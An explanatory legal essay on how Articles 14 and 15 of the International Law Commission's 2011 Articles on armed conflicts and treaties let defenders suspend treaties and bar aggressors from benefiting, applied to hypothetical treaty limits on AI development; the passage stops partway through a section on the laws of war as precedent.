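# Self-defence, aggression and the suspension of treaties: Articles 14 and 15 of the International Law Commission's 2011 text, applied to limits on AI development

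## What the 2011 Articles say about treaties in wartime

The Articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties are 18 draft rules, with an annex, on how war affects treaties between states. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, adopted them in 2011. They are not themselves a treaty. Article 14 lets a state that is defending itself suspend treaty obligations that get in the way of its defence, and Article 15 bars an aggressor from dropping treaty obligations when that would benefit it. The other articles apply to a state at war whether or not it started the war, and Articles 14 and 15 are hard to understand without them.

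The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) gives the full text, with the Commission's commentary under each article. The Articles define a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, and an armed conflict as a resort to armed force between states or protracted fighting between a government and organised armed groups. The commentary extends the definition of armed conflict to an occupation that nobody resists and a blockade in which nobody fires. The Articles also cover treaties between a state at war and a state at peace, which matters for any agreement with many members.

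### Why the Vienna Convention left war out

The general rules on making, reading and ending treaties are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Under Article 73, the Convention does not prejudge any question that may arise "from the outbreak of hostilities between States". The Commission, which drafted the Convention, decided in 1963 to leave this subject out. It thought that a study of how hostilities affect treaties would inevitably involve the UN Charter's rules on force and whether the particular hostilities were lawful. Diplomats at the Vienna conference then added Article 73 to make the omission explicit. A separate reservation, Article 75, covers any treaty obligations an aggressor might incur through measures taken under the Charter.

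The vocabulary comes from the Vienna Convention. Terminating a treaty ends it for all its parties, while a state that withdraws leaves it in force among the others. Suspension keeps the treaty in being but temporarily releases the states concerned from performing it towards one another. Under Article 72 of the Convention, they must meanwhile refrain from acts that tend to obstruct its resumption. That duty applies to suspensions under the Convention or under the treaty's own terms, and the 2011 Articles contain no counterpart to it. It is therefore open to argument whether the duty also binds a state that suspends a treaty because of a war.

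The Commission returned to the subject four decades later, in 2004, when it put the topic on its programme of work and appointed the British jurist Ian Brownlie as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. Brownlie produced four reports between 2005 and 2008, and in 2008 the Commission adopted a first version and sent it to governments for comment. After Brownlie resigned, the Commission appointed Lucius Caflisch in 2009 to replace him, and Caflisch revised the draft in response to the governments' comments. The Commission adopted the final text in May 2011 and the commentary that August.

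### Which treaties survive

Under Article 3, the existence of an armed conflict does not "ipso facto" (by that fact alone) terminate or suspend a treaty. Some older law was harsher. In 1817 a British admiralty court called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations end with the first hostility. The US Supreme Court held in 1823 that war at most suspends treaties that aim at perpetuity and deal with war as well as peace. In 1929 the same court said that boundary treaties and similar agreements remain in force, but that war annuls treaties of amity and alliance, which have "a political character". The commentary describes a narrower modern view, which confines termination to political treaties, treaties incompatible with hostilities, and treaties that a state cannot keep consistently with its wartime policy. These exceptions matter a great deal for an arms agreement between rivals, because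 such an agreement is highly political.

Article 3 is also weaker than it looks, because it does not presume that treaties continue in wartime. The Commission considered such a presumption and decided against it, partly because it doubted that the presumption would reflect existing law. Caflisch makes the same point in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, an introductory note from 2015. The article only removes the opposite assumption, that war automatically ends or suspends treaties. A state still has to make its case whether it wants to leave a treaty or keep it in force.

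The Commission arranged the next four articles in order of priority. First, if a treaty has terms on its own operation in wartime, those terms apply (Article 4). Few treaties have such terms, as Estonia's delegate remarked in a 2017 debate in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee (United Nations, *Sixth Committee Delegates Question Differences between Effects of Domestic, International Armed Conflict*).

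If the treaty has no such terms, or they don't settle the question, the lawyer turns to the ordinary rules of interpretation (Article 5), which start from the meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The Commission refused to add a reference to what the parties intended. Drafters rarely leave any sign of what they intended for wartime. When they do, it is most likely in a clause that Article 4 already covers, and the commentary calls writing such clauses "a practice worth encouraging".

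If the treaty's text still gives no answer, Article 6 calls for considering "all relevant factors" and names two groups of them. The first covers the treaty's subject matter, object and purpose, content and number of parties. The second covers the territorial extent, scale, intensity and duration of the fighting. Caflisch gives the example of an air transport agreement, which might well continue to operate away from the zones of hostilities. The commentary gives little guidance on how to weigh these factors, beyond a policy preference for reducing the conflict's effect on treaties with many parties outside it.

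The Commission considered making the lawfulness of the war a factor in Article 6, but chose to deal with it in Articles 14 to 16 instead. Until those articles are applied, the same rules govern an invader and the country it has invaded.

Article 7 refers to the annex, a list of twelve kinds of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue in wartime, in whole or in part:

- treaties on the law of armed conflict, including humanitarian law
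- treaties on permanent regimes or status, including boundaries
- multilateral law-making treaties
- treaties on international criminal justice
- treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation, and agreements on private rights
- human rights treaties
- environmental treaties
- treaties on international watercourses
- treaties on aquifers
- the founding instruments of international organisations
- treaties on the peaceful settlement of disputes
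- treaties on diplomatic and consular relations

Each entry in the list creates a presumption, which a state can rebut, that treaties of that kind continue in wartime. Arms control is not on the list. Because the list is only indicative, the omission does not mean that arms treaties lapse, but a state defending one starts without a presumption in its favour unless the treaty falls under another entry.

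Some arms treaties could fit the articles' list of treaties whose subject matter implies that they continue during armed conflict. A ban on using a weapon in battle has a fair claim to belong to the law of armed conflict, stronger than that of a ceiling on what a state may build in peacetime. A treaty with many parties might count as law-making, which the British jurist Arnold McNair, whom the commentary quotes, defined as creating rules for the parties' future conduct. McNair's examples include the 1928 Paris pact renouncing war, so a treaty can qualify even if its subject is close to war and peace. An agreement between two states would not fit this category. If a treaty sets up an inspectorate with its own governing bodies, the entry on treaties that found international organisations might protect the inspectorate, though perhaps not every limit it polices.

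Even if a treaty survives the outbreak of war, it may do little to bind enemies to each other. The commentary reproduces a 1948 letter in which the US State Department took the view that war had left non-political multilateral treaties in force, but had ended or suspended their execution between opposing belligerents. On that view, a treaty still binds neutral states, and binds each belligerent towards them, but the belligerents, whose conduct matters most, owe each other nothing under it until peace is made.

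Governments have shown little enthusiasm for the annex. In the 2017 debate, Israel and the African Group asked for general criteria in place of a list, and Malaysia found the entries on law-making and on commerce unclear. The commentary acknowledges that the list relies particularly on United States practice and that more evidence from other states is unlikely to emerge.

### Notice, objection and partial suspension

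Under Article 9, a state that intends to terminate, leave or suspend a treaty because of an armed conflict must notify the other parties or the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers. The notice takes effect when the other parties receive it, unless it names a later date. The state may go ahead unless another party objects "within a reasonable time". If one does, the states concerned must seek a settlement by the peaceful means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, which include negotiation, mediation, arbitration and the courts.

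The Commission adapted this rule from Article 65 of the Vienna Convention but removed the fixed time limits. Under the Convention, the other parties normally have at least three months to object, and either side can start conciliation if a dispute is still unresolved after twelve months. The Commission thought fixed limits were unrealistic in a war but that having no limit would make the rule ineffective, so it compromised on a "reasonable" time. If the parties disagree about what is reasonable, the commentary leaves the question to the same settlement procedure that the objection is supposed to start, which is not much help to a government that has to decide quickly.

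Notice takes effect on receipt, but according to the commentary, an objection leaves the matter open until the states reach a diplomatic or legal settlement. Neither the article nor the commentary specifies whether the notifying state must keep performing the treaty until then. If the two states are at war with each other, a settlement could easily take as long as the war lasts.

Suspension need not cover a whole treaty, although under Article 11 that is the default. A state may set aside some clauses and leave the rest in operation only if:

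1. the clauses are separable from the remainder in their application;
2. acceptance of those clauses was not an essential basis of the other parties' consent to the treaty as a whole; and
3. continued performance of the remainder would not be unjust.

The last condition goes back to an American proposal at the Vienna conference, which addressed the worry that a state might drop the part of a bargain that burdens it and hold the other side to the rest. If an arms agreement combines a ceiling on weapons, inspections and an emergency telephone line, the telephone line can probably be separated from the rest. The ceiling and the inspections probably can't be separated from each other, because each side is likely to have accepted inspectors only in return for the ceiling, and the ceiling only because inspectors would check it.

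### Where the lawfulness of the war comes in

The Commission took Articles 14 and 15 from a 1985 resolution of the Institute of International Law, a private learned society. The articles depend on two terms from the law of the United Nations Charter, self-defence and aggression. Self-defence is the right to use force in answer to an armed attack, alone or with allies. Article 51 of the Charter preserves this right until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and requires states to report immediately to the Council any measures they take in self-defence. Aggression is, roughly, unlawful armed force by one state against another. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of aggression*, resolution 3314 of 1974, treats the first use of force in breach of the Charter as prima facie evidence of aggression, but leaves the Security Council free to conclude otherwise.

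Under Article 14, a state exercising self-defence in accordance with the UN Charter is "entitled to suspend in whole or in part" the operation of a treaty, but only insofar as that operation is incompatible with its right of self-defence. The article gives no right to terminate. Article 15 bars an aggressor from terminating, withdrawing from or suspending a treaty because of the conflict it caused "if the effect would be to the benefit of that State". Article 16 leaves Security Council decisions unaffected.

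Under the commentary to Article 14, a state that suspends a treaty in self-defence remains subject to whatever rules of international law govern notification, opposition, time limits and peaceful settlement. It should therefore expect to give notice, as any other state would.

### What force the text has

Unlike a treaty, the Articles do not bind states by themselves. A rule in them is binding only if it is also part of customary law, the general practice that states accept as legally required, or if a treaty contains the same obligation. Some of the text has a good claim to be custom, above all the principle in Article 3, while other parts are closer to proposals. Singapore's delegate told the Sixth Committee in 2017 that Articles 2, 5, 6 and 7 and the annex could count as "progressive development", the UN's term for developing the law rather than recording existing law. Bangladesh's delegate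 mentioned Article 15 in the same context.

In 2011 the Commission recommended that the General Assembly take note of the Articles and consider a convention later. The Assembly took note of them in resolution 66/99 of December 2011, which annexed the text and commended it to governments without deciding on its future. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 69th session* records that when the Assembly returned to the subject in 2014, several delegations opposed an eventual convention while others could imagine one. The Assembly asked for written comments and postponed the matter for three years.

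By 2017 opinion was generally against a convention, at least for the time being. Greece still favoured one in due course, and Portugal thought the text generally suitable. The African Group opposed a binding instrument, and Russia and Malaysia called the idea premature. For the United States, Simonoff (2017), in *Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, praised the Articles as practical guidance that reflects the continuity of treaty obligations in wartime "when reasonable". Article 3 does not contain that qualification. In its resolution that December, *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2017), the UN General Assembly invited states to use the Articles "as a reference whenever appropriate" and said it would return to the subject "at an appropriate time".

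That time does not seem to have come. The International Law Commission's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, an online guide last updated in June 2022, lists no Assembly action after 2017. The topic is also absent from the provisional agenda items for autumn 2026 in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session*. Consulting the Articles is still optional for governments.

### Limits on AI development

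Development limits are treaty obligations that restrict the building of advanced AI, such as a ceiling on the computation in a training run (the weeks or months of computing that produce a model), a register of advanced chips, and inspection of data centres. As of early December 2026 no binding agreement between governments appears to contain such limits. In May Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which seemed likely to end a two-year freeze (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In September the United States and China added a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), but the summit produced no binding AI agreement (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,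 announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding concerns the use of AI and not its development, and, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how it would work. The same week Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). More widely, 29 countries have signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026), and negotiations in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to talk for two more years and no firm rules (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer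 robots*, 2026).

How war would affect a treaty limiting AI development is hypothetical for now, but the Articles give some idea of how the argument would go. Suppose the United States and China signed a ceiling on training runs that did not mention war, and then fought each other. The outbreak of war alone would not end the ceiling. The factors in Article 6 would support arguments both for and against suspension. The treaty has only two parties, both of them fighting, and it restrains a technology with obvious military uses, all of which favours suspension. But if the parties agreed the ceiling because they feared losing control of AI systems, that danger would continue during the war. The annex would offer no clear presumption. Each government would have a respectable argument, and each would probably then invoke Article 14.

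The weight that Articles 14 and 15 should carry is disputed. The Commission treated attacker and defender differently so that no state would gain by starting a war. A rival view is that the law of treaties should not depend on whether a war is lawful, because both sides will claim to be the victim and that will weaken the treaty. On arms agreements, some would let self-defence override a limit that hampers the defence. Others answer that states accept such limits with war in mind, so a limit binds even the victim of an attack.

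## The case for treating attacker and defender differently

The Commission wrote Article 14 to stop an attacker from holding its victim to treaties that hinder the victim's defence, and Article 15 to stop an attacker from using its own war to escape treaties. Suppose two neighbours have agreed to open their air bases to each other's inspectors at a few days' notice, and one then invades the other. The invasion breaks the UN Charter but not the inspection treaty. If the law took no account of who started the war, the invader could keep demanding entry to the bases from which its victim was fighting back, and the victim would have to argue from the general factors in Article 6 that it could suspend the treaty. Or, if the invader found the inspections inconvenient, it might suspend them by citing the war.

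In its commentary, the International Law Commission warns of an imbalance in which an attacker that had ignored the Charter's ban on force could still require strict application of the rest of the law, and so deprive the attacked state of some or all of its right to defend itself. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 3058th meeting* (2010), Caflisch, the special rapporteur, told members that both rules aimed to bring a moral dimension into this part of the law, and compared Article 15 to a French saying that ill-gotten gains never profit anyone.

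Treaty law already contained a narrower version of the same idea. Under Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot leave a treaty because performance has become impossible or circumstances have fundamentally changed if it caused this by breaching an obligation it owed to the other parties. A war of aggression is a very clear breach. Article 15 applies the same reasoning to the effects of war on treaties, which the Convention does not cover. Article 14 fills a different gap, because Article 51 of the UN Charter prevents the Charter's own provisions from impairing self-defence but does not mention other treaties.

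The argument from incentives, which the commentary does not spell out, is strong for arms agreements. Such agreements usually require several months' notice of withdrawal. If a state could suspend one as soon as it was at war, it could start a border clash to get out faster than the withdrawal clause allows. A government that regretted a ceiling on AI training runs would face the same temptation. A state that is ready to start a war will hardly worry about losing a treaty right, so the rule matters more for neutral parties, judges and arbitrators, who have to decide whether the attacker's suspension counts.

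The principle has had broad support. In a 2006 debate, according to a United Nations meeting record, Teodor Melescanu asked the other members of the International Law Commission to distinguish as far as possible between kinds of conflict, including self-defence and aggression. Ian Brownlie, the special rapporteur at the time, had drafted the opposite rule. Governments commented in 2010, and the Commission published some of their comments that May. Iran argued that no state may benefit from its own wrongful act. Austria had "no doubts" that the victim of an armed attack should be able to suspend a treaty incompatible with its defence, though it had several questions about the drafting. When the Sixth Committee discussed the finished text in 2011, delegations welcomed both articles, according to a United Nations summary of the debate.

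### What a defender may suspend

Under Article 14, only a state exercising self-defence has the right to suspend treaties. The right extends to collective self-defence, so an ally that comes to the victim's aid may suspend its own treaties too. The article does not cover civil wars. The International Law Commission explains in the commentary that it had in mind self-defence within the meaning of Article 51 of the UN Charter, so a government fighting rebels at home has to argue for suspension under Article 6.

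The phrase "in accordance with the Charter of the United Nations" in Article 14 brings in every legal condition on self-defence, including the terms of Article 51 and the requirement that the response be necessary and proportionate. It also brings in old disputes, such as whether a state may strike first when it sees an attack coming. A state that was never attacked cannot rely on Article 14, however sincerely it believes in its cause. Caflisch acknowledged in 2010 that states claiming self-defence do not always meet the conditions, and that their suspensions might then be illegal.

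The defender may suspend a treaty only "insofar as" its operation is incompatible with self-defence. This wording is narrower than the International Law Commission's first version, printed in its 2008 report, which covered "a treaty incompatible with the exercise of that right". Under that draft, a state could suspend the whole treaty if the treaty as a whole conflicted with its defence. Under the 2011 text, it has to determine how far the conflict extends. For example, a country whose air bases are open to inspectors could stop the visits, but it would have no ground for suspending a clause in the same treaty that required both sides to publish old budget figures. The commentary does not explain how much a treaty must hinder self-defence to be incompatible with it, and most arguments about arms limits will depend on that question.

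Article 14 allows a state acting in self-defence to suspend a treaty "in whole or in part". Under Article 11, partial suspension is the exception and is subject to conditions. Austria asked in 2010 whether those conditions also bind a state acting in self-defence, and complained that the commentary did not address the question. The final commentary to Article 14 still does not mention Article 11.

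A treaty might combine a ceiling on training runs with a register of advanced chips because neither side would have accepted one without the other. If Article 11 applies, a defender that needs larger training runs could suspend the ceiling only by suspending the register too. But if the register does not hamper its defence, Article 14 gives it no right to suspend the register. The more sensible reading is probably that Article 14 itself determines what the defender may suspend, so it may suspend the ceiling alone. This would disadvantage the attacker, but it is not obvious why a rule about fairness between treaty partners should protect the attacker.

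Article 14 lets a defender suspend a treaty but not terminate it. Austria asked why, and a delegation in the Sixth Committee suggested in 2011 that the article could have provided for termination too. The commentary gives no reason for the limit, but an obvious one is that self-defence is temporary, so a right that exists to support it should be temporary too. Article 13, the general rule on resuming treaties after a war, seems not to apply here, since the commentary confines it to treaties suspended because of the factors in Article 6. A treaty that a defender has suspended presumably comes back into operation once it no longer obstructs lawful defence, which could be before the war is over.

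While a treaty is suspended, the defender may have to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct its resumption. Article 72 of the Vienna Convention imposes this duty, and Caflisch told the Commission that he thought it applied by analogy to wartime suspensions. If so, a defender that suspended an inspection scheme should not remove the inspectors' cameras and seals unless its defence required it.

A defender risks less by delaying suspension. Under Article 12, a state that knows the facts and still agrees, expressly or by its conduct, that a treaty continues can no longer suspend it because of the conflict. According to the commentary, that rule concerns the rights set out in earlier articles. Article 14 comes later, so a defender that kept performing a treaty in the first months of a war can argue that it still has its right under that article.

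In 2007 a member of the Commission called for a faster procedure by which a state acting in self-defence could end or suspend bilateral treaties with the aggressor, according to a United Nations record of the meeting. The final text applies the ordinary procedure instead, so at least on paper the aggressor may object when the defender suspends a treaty.

### Treaties that self-defence does not override

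Read alone, Article 14 would let a defender suspend any treaty that hindered its defence, including the laws of war. Austria noticed this and asked for a phrase making the right subject to the general factors now in Article 6. One government wanted at least the commentary to exclude rules meant for wartime. Caflisch thought a cross-reference would improve the article itself. The Commission instead put the limit in the commentary, which makes Article 14 subject to Articles 6 and 7. Self-defence does not justify a result that armed conflict in general would not justify. The right therefore does not prevail over treaty provisions designed for armed conflict, such as the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians.

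The 1985 resolution was firmer on human rights than the Articles are. Its Article 4 ruled out unilateral suspension of treaty provisions that protect the human person, unless the treaty provided otherwise, and the International Law Commission notes that the Institute adopted it by 36 votes to none with two abstentions. The Articles contain only a rebuttable presumption that human rights treaties continue. Under their Article 10, however, suspending a treaty does not release a state from duties that bind it independently of the treaty, so a defender remains subject to customary law on the same subject.

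It is unclear what Article 14 adds, since any state at war can already argue for suspension under Article 6. One government told the Commission that the power to suspend could not be wider in self-defence than in armed conflict generally. If that is right, the defender gains little from a separate article. The difference is probably that Article 6 lists factors to weigh, whereas Article 14 lets the defender suspend a treaty simply because it obstructs lawful defence. The defender would not also have to show that the number of parties or the scale of the fighting favours suspension. Articles 6 and 7 would then protect only those treaties that states plainly meant to keep in wartime. Supporters of a limit on weapons or AI development would have to show from its terms and purpose that it is one of them.

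### States outside the war

The commentary expects Article 14 to apply mainly to treaties between the attacker and its victim, but does not exclude treaties between the victim and states outside the war. A neutral country can therefore lose treaty rights because another state broke the Charter. Austria objected to this feature of the draft as a whole. It suggested that a state at war might suspend its investment treaties with neutral countries to avoid paying compensation for property destroyed in military operations. Article 14 gives some protection against that abuse, since a duty to pay compensation does not usually stop a country from defending itself. But a promise to a neutral neighbour not to admit foreign troops might well prevent a country from defending itself. Caflisch accepted that suspensions could harm third states. A third state may object under Article 9, and Article 17 preserves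 its rights under the law of neutrality, but the Articles give it no compensation.

Treaties with many parties are harder still. Austria distinguished treaties in which states exchange performances with one another from those in which each party owes its obligations to all the others, and asked the Commission to consider the consequences. Article 14 does not make this distinction, although it matters in practice. A defender can withdraw landing rights from one country's airlines and keep granting them to the rest. But exceeding a ceiling on training runs means suspending it towards neutral states as well as the attacker.

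### Self-defence as an excuse

The law already had another way to deal with a defender that fails to perform a treaty. In 1959 Gerald Fitzmaurice, then the Commission's special rapporteur on the law of treaties, proposed general grounds that justify non-performance. The contents pages of his report include "Legitimate military self-defence" alongside impossibility, civil disturbances and reprisals. A similar rule now appears in the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which cover the consequences of breaking international obligations. Under their Article 21, an act is not wrongful if it is a lawful measure of self-defence taken in conformity with the UN Charter.

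An excuse and a suspension have different effects. Suppose that a defender exceeds a ceiling on training runs. If it relies on Article 21 as an excuse, it has an answer to anyone who accuses it of a breach, but the ceiling stays in operation and the attacker, which has no such excuse, remains bound. If the defender instead suspends the ceiling under Article 14, suspension usually releases both states from having to observe it towards each other. The attacker would then also be free to exceed the ceiling, even though Article 15 would have prevented it from suspending the ceiling on its own initiative.

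A well-advised government might therefore prefer the excuse, especially as Article 21 does not require it to warn its enemy what it plans to build. But suspension is done openly, so other parties know which obligations still apply, and the defender does not have to justify each act separately.

The excuse has limits much like those on suspension. According to a secretariat study quoted in the International Law Commission's 2008 report, self-defence may justify failing to perform certain treaties, but it does not excuse breaches of humanitarian law or of non-derogable human rights, which states may not set aside even in an emergency.

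Article 21 of the text on state responsibility makes the argument over Article 14 matter less. Even if governments rejected Article 14 altogether, a state under attack could still plead self-defence for not performing many of its treaties. In 2010 Shinya Murase, a member who doubted that the Commission needed to deal with self-defence in the law of treaties, still thought that it might want to keep its rule because the text on state responsibility already had one.

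### What an aggressor may not do

Article 15, "Prohibition of benefit to an aggressor State", covers only aggression within the meaning of the Charter and resolution 3314, not every illegal use of force. Caflisch considered extending it to all force prohibited by Article 2(4) of the Charter, but preferred not to. According to the International Law Commission's record of the debate, he pointed out that Article 39 of the Charter, on the Security Council's powers, and the statute of the International Criminal Court both use the concept of aggression. He also wanted to limit the rule to its purpose of dealing with states that commit armed aggression and then try to avoid their treaty obligations. He was not adamant about this, and had broader wording ready in case the Commission wanted it.

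Some governments had asked the Commission to delete the reference to resolution 3314, because it might hold back the development of the law or encourage states to label one another aggressors unilaterally. Caflisch found neither argument very relevant. In the Sixth Committee in 2011, one view was that the broader rule he had declined to propose would be preferable. Another was that Article 15 should not be read as necessarily exempting illegal force that falls short of aggression.

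Article 15's narrow wording leaves a gap. If the Security Council found that seizing a few border posts was not grave enough to count as aggression, the state that seized them could suspend treaties under Article 6, just as the country it attacked could. But if any unlawful shot could trigger Article 15, there would be many more accusations to sort out, and it is harder to judge who fired first in a border skirmish than who launched an invasion.

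The armed conflict must also result from the aggression. The Commission added this requirement after critics pointed out that, under the 2008 draft, a state once found to be an aggressor would still be treated as one in every later war, even if it was the victim. Another argument was that other factors come into play in a long war, so whatever the aggressor gains by leaving a treaty may no longer stem from the aggression alone. Caflisch appreciated the subtlety of this argument but thought that accepting it would amount to approving the aggressor's actions, and he opposed any weakening of the rule.

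The last condition is benefit, and members of the Commission argued over whether to have it. Some would have barred every aggressor from using its war to set treaties aside. The view that prevailed bars only an aggressor that would gain by doing so, which raises the question of how to measure the gain. An aggressor therefore keeps a fair amount of freedom. It may still:

- suspend a treaty if it gains nothing by doing so, for instance one that mostly burdens the other side;
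- rely on the treaty's own terms about wartime, for which the commentary makes an exception even after a finding of aggression;
- agree with the other parties to suspend or change the treaty, as Article 8 allows;
- invoke grounds other than the war, such as another party's material breach, which Article 18 preserves (though not, under the Vienna Convention, a change of circumstances that its own aggression brought about);
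- suspend treaties because of a different war, in which it is not the aggressor.

According to the commentary, an aggressor's notice of suspension has no effect when Article 15 applies. The aggressor stays bound by the treaty, even though its victim may be entitled to suspend it.

### The phrase that the Commission dropped

Articles 14 and 15 closely follow Articles 7 and 9 of the 1985 resolution, though the Commission changed some of the wording in 2008 and more in 2011.

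| | 1985 resolution | 2008 draft | 2011 Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a defender may suspend | A treaty incompatible with self-defence | A treaty incompatible with self-defence | A treaty, so far as its operation is incompatible with self-defence |
| If the Security Council later finds that the defender was the aggressor | Suspension is subject to any consequences | No provision | No provision |
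| What an aggressor may not do to its own benefit | Terminate or suspend | Terminate, withdraw or suspend | Terminate, withdraw or suspend |
| Required link with a war | None | The step is a consequence of an armed conflict | The step is a consequence of a conflict that results from the aggression |

Most of these changes are refinements. Only one caused a dispute inside the Commission, the removal of the closing phrase of the Institute's Article 7. That phrase made a defender's suspension "subject to any consequences resulting from a later determination by the Security Council" that the defender was the aggressor. The Commission's Drafting Committee first adopted the Institute's article unchanged. The full Commission objected to the phrase and sent the article back, and the committee removed the phrase. The Commission's online guide dates the first version to 4 June 2008 and the revision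 to 9 and 10 July.

Caflisch defended the deletion in 2010. He said that the Commission could not constantly change its mind, that the Articles concerned the law of treaties, and that a clause about the consequences of a Security Council finding might exceed the Commission's mandate. He added that a separate article already preserved the Council's decisions.

The appeal to consistency concerns the Commission's working habits and has little to do with the merits. The argument about the mandate is hard to reconcile with Article 15, which gives aggression a consequence in treaty law and relies heavily on the Council to identify it. Caflisch himself told the same meeting that the law of treaties and the law on the use of force were inseparable. His point about the separate article, now Article 16, is stronger, but that article only leaves the Council's decisions unaffected. If the Council named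 an aggressor and did nothing more, Article 16 would not settle what became of the suspended treaty, whereas the Institute's phrase would at least have indicated that the finding had consequences.

Still, a state that falsely claims self-defence gains little under the 2011 text. Article 14 gives it no right to suspend a treaty, because its self-defence must accord with the Charter. If the Council then identifies it as the aggressor and it has benefited, its notice of suspension has no effect under Article 15.

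The two texts differ when the aggressor has not benefited from the suspension. The Institute's phrase covered "any consequences", whether or not the aggressor benefited. Under the Commission's text, an aggressor that gained nothing can still try to justify the suspension under Article 6, as if it had never claimed self-defence. This is a small loss of protection. A more practical problem may be that a foreign ministry reading Article 14 alone will find no warning that its claim could later fail.

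Article 8 of the Institute's 1985 resolution also required a state complying with a Security Council resolution on aggression or threats to peace to terminate or suspend any treaty incompatible with the Council's resolution. The Commission replaced that duty with the neutral wording of Article 16 and left the rest to Article 103 of the Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over those in other agreements. Iran thought even Article 16 was unnecessary. Caflisch conceded that it might be, but preferred to keep it for clarity.

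### The shortage of practice

The Commission had little practice to draw on when it wrote these rules. Some governments complained in 2010 that the draft contained too much doctrine and too little practice. Caflisch agreed to look for more but warned members not to expect much, because the subject was "not blessed with an abundance of accessible practice". The 2011 commentary to Articles 14 and 15 gives no example of a state that suspended a treaty in self-defence, or of an aggressor whose suspension failed because of its aggression. Its footnotes to the two articles cite the 1985 resolution and the Geneva Conventions. Caflisch's introductory note, written some years later, explains both articles but adds no cases.

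This weakens any claim that the two articles state customary law, which depends on what states do as well as on what they approve of. Some delegations made a similar point in the Sixth Committee in 2011, saying the General Assembly should call a conference on a convention only once states were applying the Articles in practice and had widely accepted the rules. For now the case for Articles 14 and 15 rests mainly on the strength of their reasoning and on governments' stated support for the principle. Ukraine's suspension of the ban on anti-personnel mines during Russia's invasion is the obvious place to look for firmer support.

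## The case for leaving the lawfulness of the war out of it

The Commission began its work on the subject with the opposite rule. Brownlie (2005), in *First report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, proposed a draft article 10 headed "Legality of the conduct of the parties". Under it, a state's right to end or suspend a treaty because of a war would not have depended on whether either side had acted lawfully under general international law or the UN Charter. An invader would have had the same right to do so as the country it had invaded.

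Brownlie's first reason was legal security. Unless someone has the authority to declare a use of force illegal, a state that calls its enemy's use of force illegal is serving its own interests, and treaty relations become less stable. His second reason was that the Commission should avoid the law on the use of force. He then printed the three articles of the 1985 resolution that take the other view, without arguing against them. His draft article 11 preserved the effects of Security Council decisions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace and acts of aggression. The Council could therefore still have ordered an aggressor to keep performing a treaty.

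Brownlie may not have expected the draft to survive. His report warned that he had included some articles he considered flawed so that the Commission would face the difficulties early. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2839th meeting* (2005), Commission member Riad Daoudi recalled that Brownlie had called draft article 10 provocative. But Brownlie was still defending the article two years later.

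### Certainty at the outbreak

Suppose fighting breaks out one night on a disputed border, and by morning each government has told the UN that the other attacked first. Airlines, banks, weapons inspectors and neutral governments need to know that day which treaties the two countries still have to perform. A lawyer can start from a treaty's words, subject and parties if the answer depends on the treaty, but if it depends on who attacked, the lawyer needs a fact that may take years to establish. A court might then decide that the country that suspended the treaty was the aggressor, and everyone who had relied on the suspension would have had no legal ground for doing so.

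Brownlie relied on this argument in 2007. According to the International Law Commission (2007), he said that his first draft had been "analytically correct", because the aggressor's identity was not always clear when a conflict broke out. The rule also suited the way the law had developed. Brownlie's first report quotes the British lawyer Cecil Hurst, who observed in 1921 that earlier writers had decided which treaties survived a war by looking at the character of the war, whereas modern ones looked at the character of the treaty. Hurst himself preferred to ask what the parties had intended, and Brownlie based his draft on that test.

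A rule that ignores the lawfulness of the war doesn't excuse aggression. The attacker still owes reparation for an unlawful war, and the Security Council can still act against the attacker. On this view, the law on the use of force already deals with aggression, so treaty law doesn't need to add a further penalty. Zdzislaw Galicki supported draft article 10 on similar grounds, warning the Commission against politicising its work or entering areas that belonged to other international bodies.

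Choung Il Chee supported it too. He quoted the English jurist W. E. Hall, who thought international law had to accept war "independently of the justice of its origin" and could only regulate its effects. Chee then cited a later writer, James Brierly, who regarded this as an admission that lawyers had failed to distinguish legal from illegal force. States have since drawn that distinction, in the 1928 pact renouncing war and in the Charter, so Hall's reason for neutrality no longer holds. That leaves Chee's practical point that, except in cases of self-defence, it is for the Security Council to decide whether a use of force is legal.

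The practical point is a good one, but a neutral rule would bring less certainty than its supporters hoped. Brownlie's own test depended on what the parties had intended when they concluded the treaty, and on the nature and extent of the conflict. Chusei Yamada objected that in many cases the parties might have had no intention about war, or none that anyone could prove. Two governments could argue about intention for as long as they could argue about who fired first. Leaving out the lawfulness of the war would therefore remove only one source of doubt, though probably the most bitter.

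### How far the laws of war are a precedent

The laws of war are the best precedent for a neutral rule. Yamada pointed out that treaties such as the Geneva Conventions apply to all belligerents, whether they are aggressors, defenders or forces acting with the Security Council's authority. The reason is close to Brownlie's. If the rules on prisoners bound only the side in the wrong, each government would declare its enemy to be in the wrong and neither would follow them.

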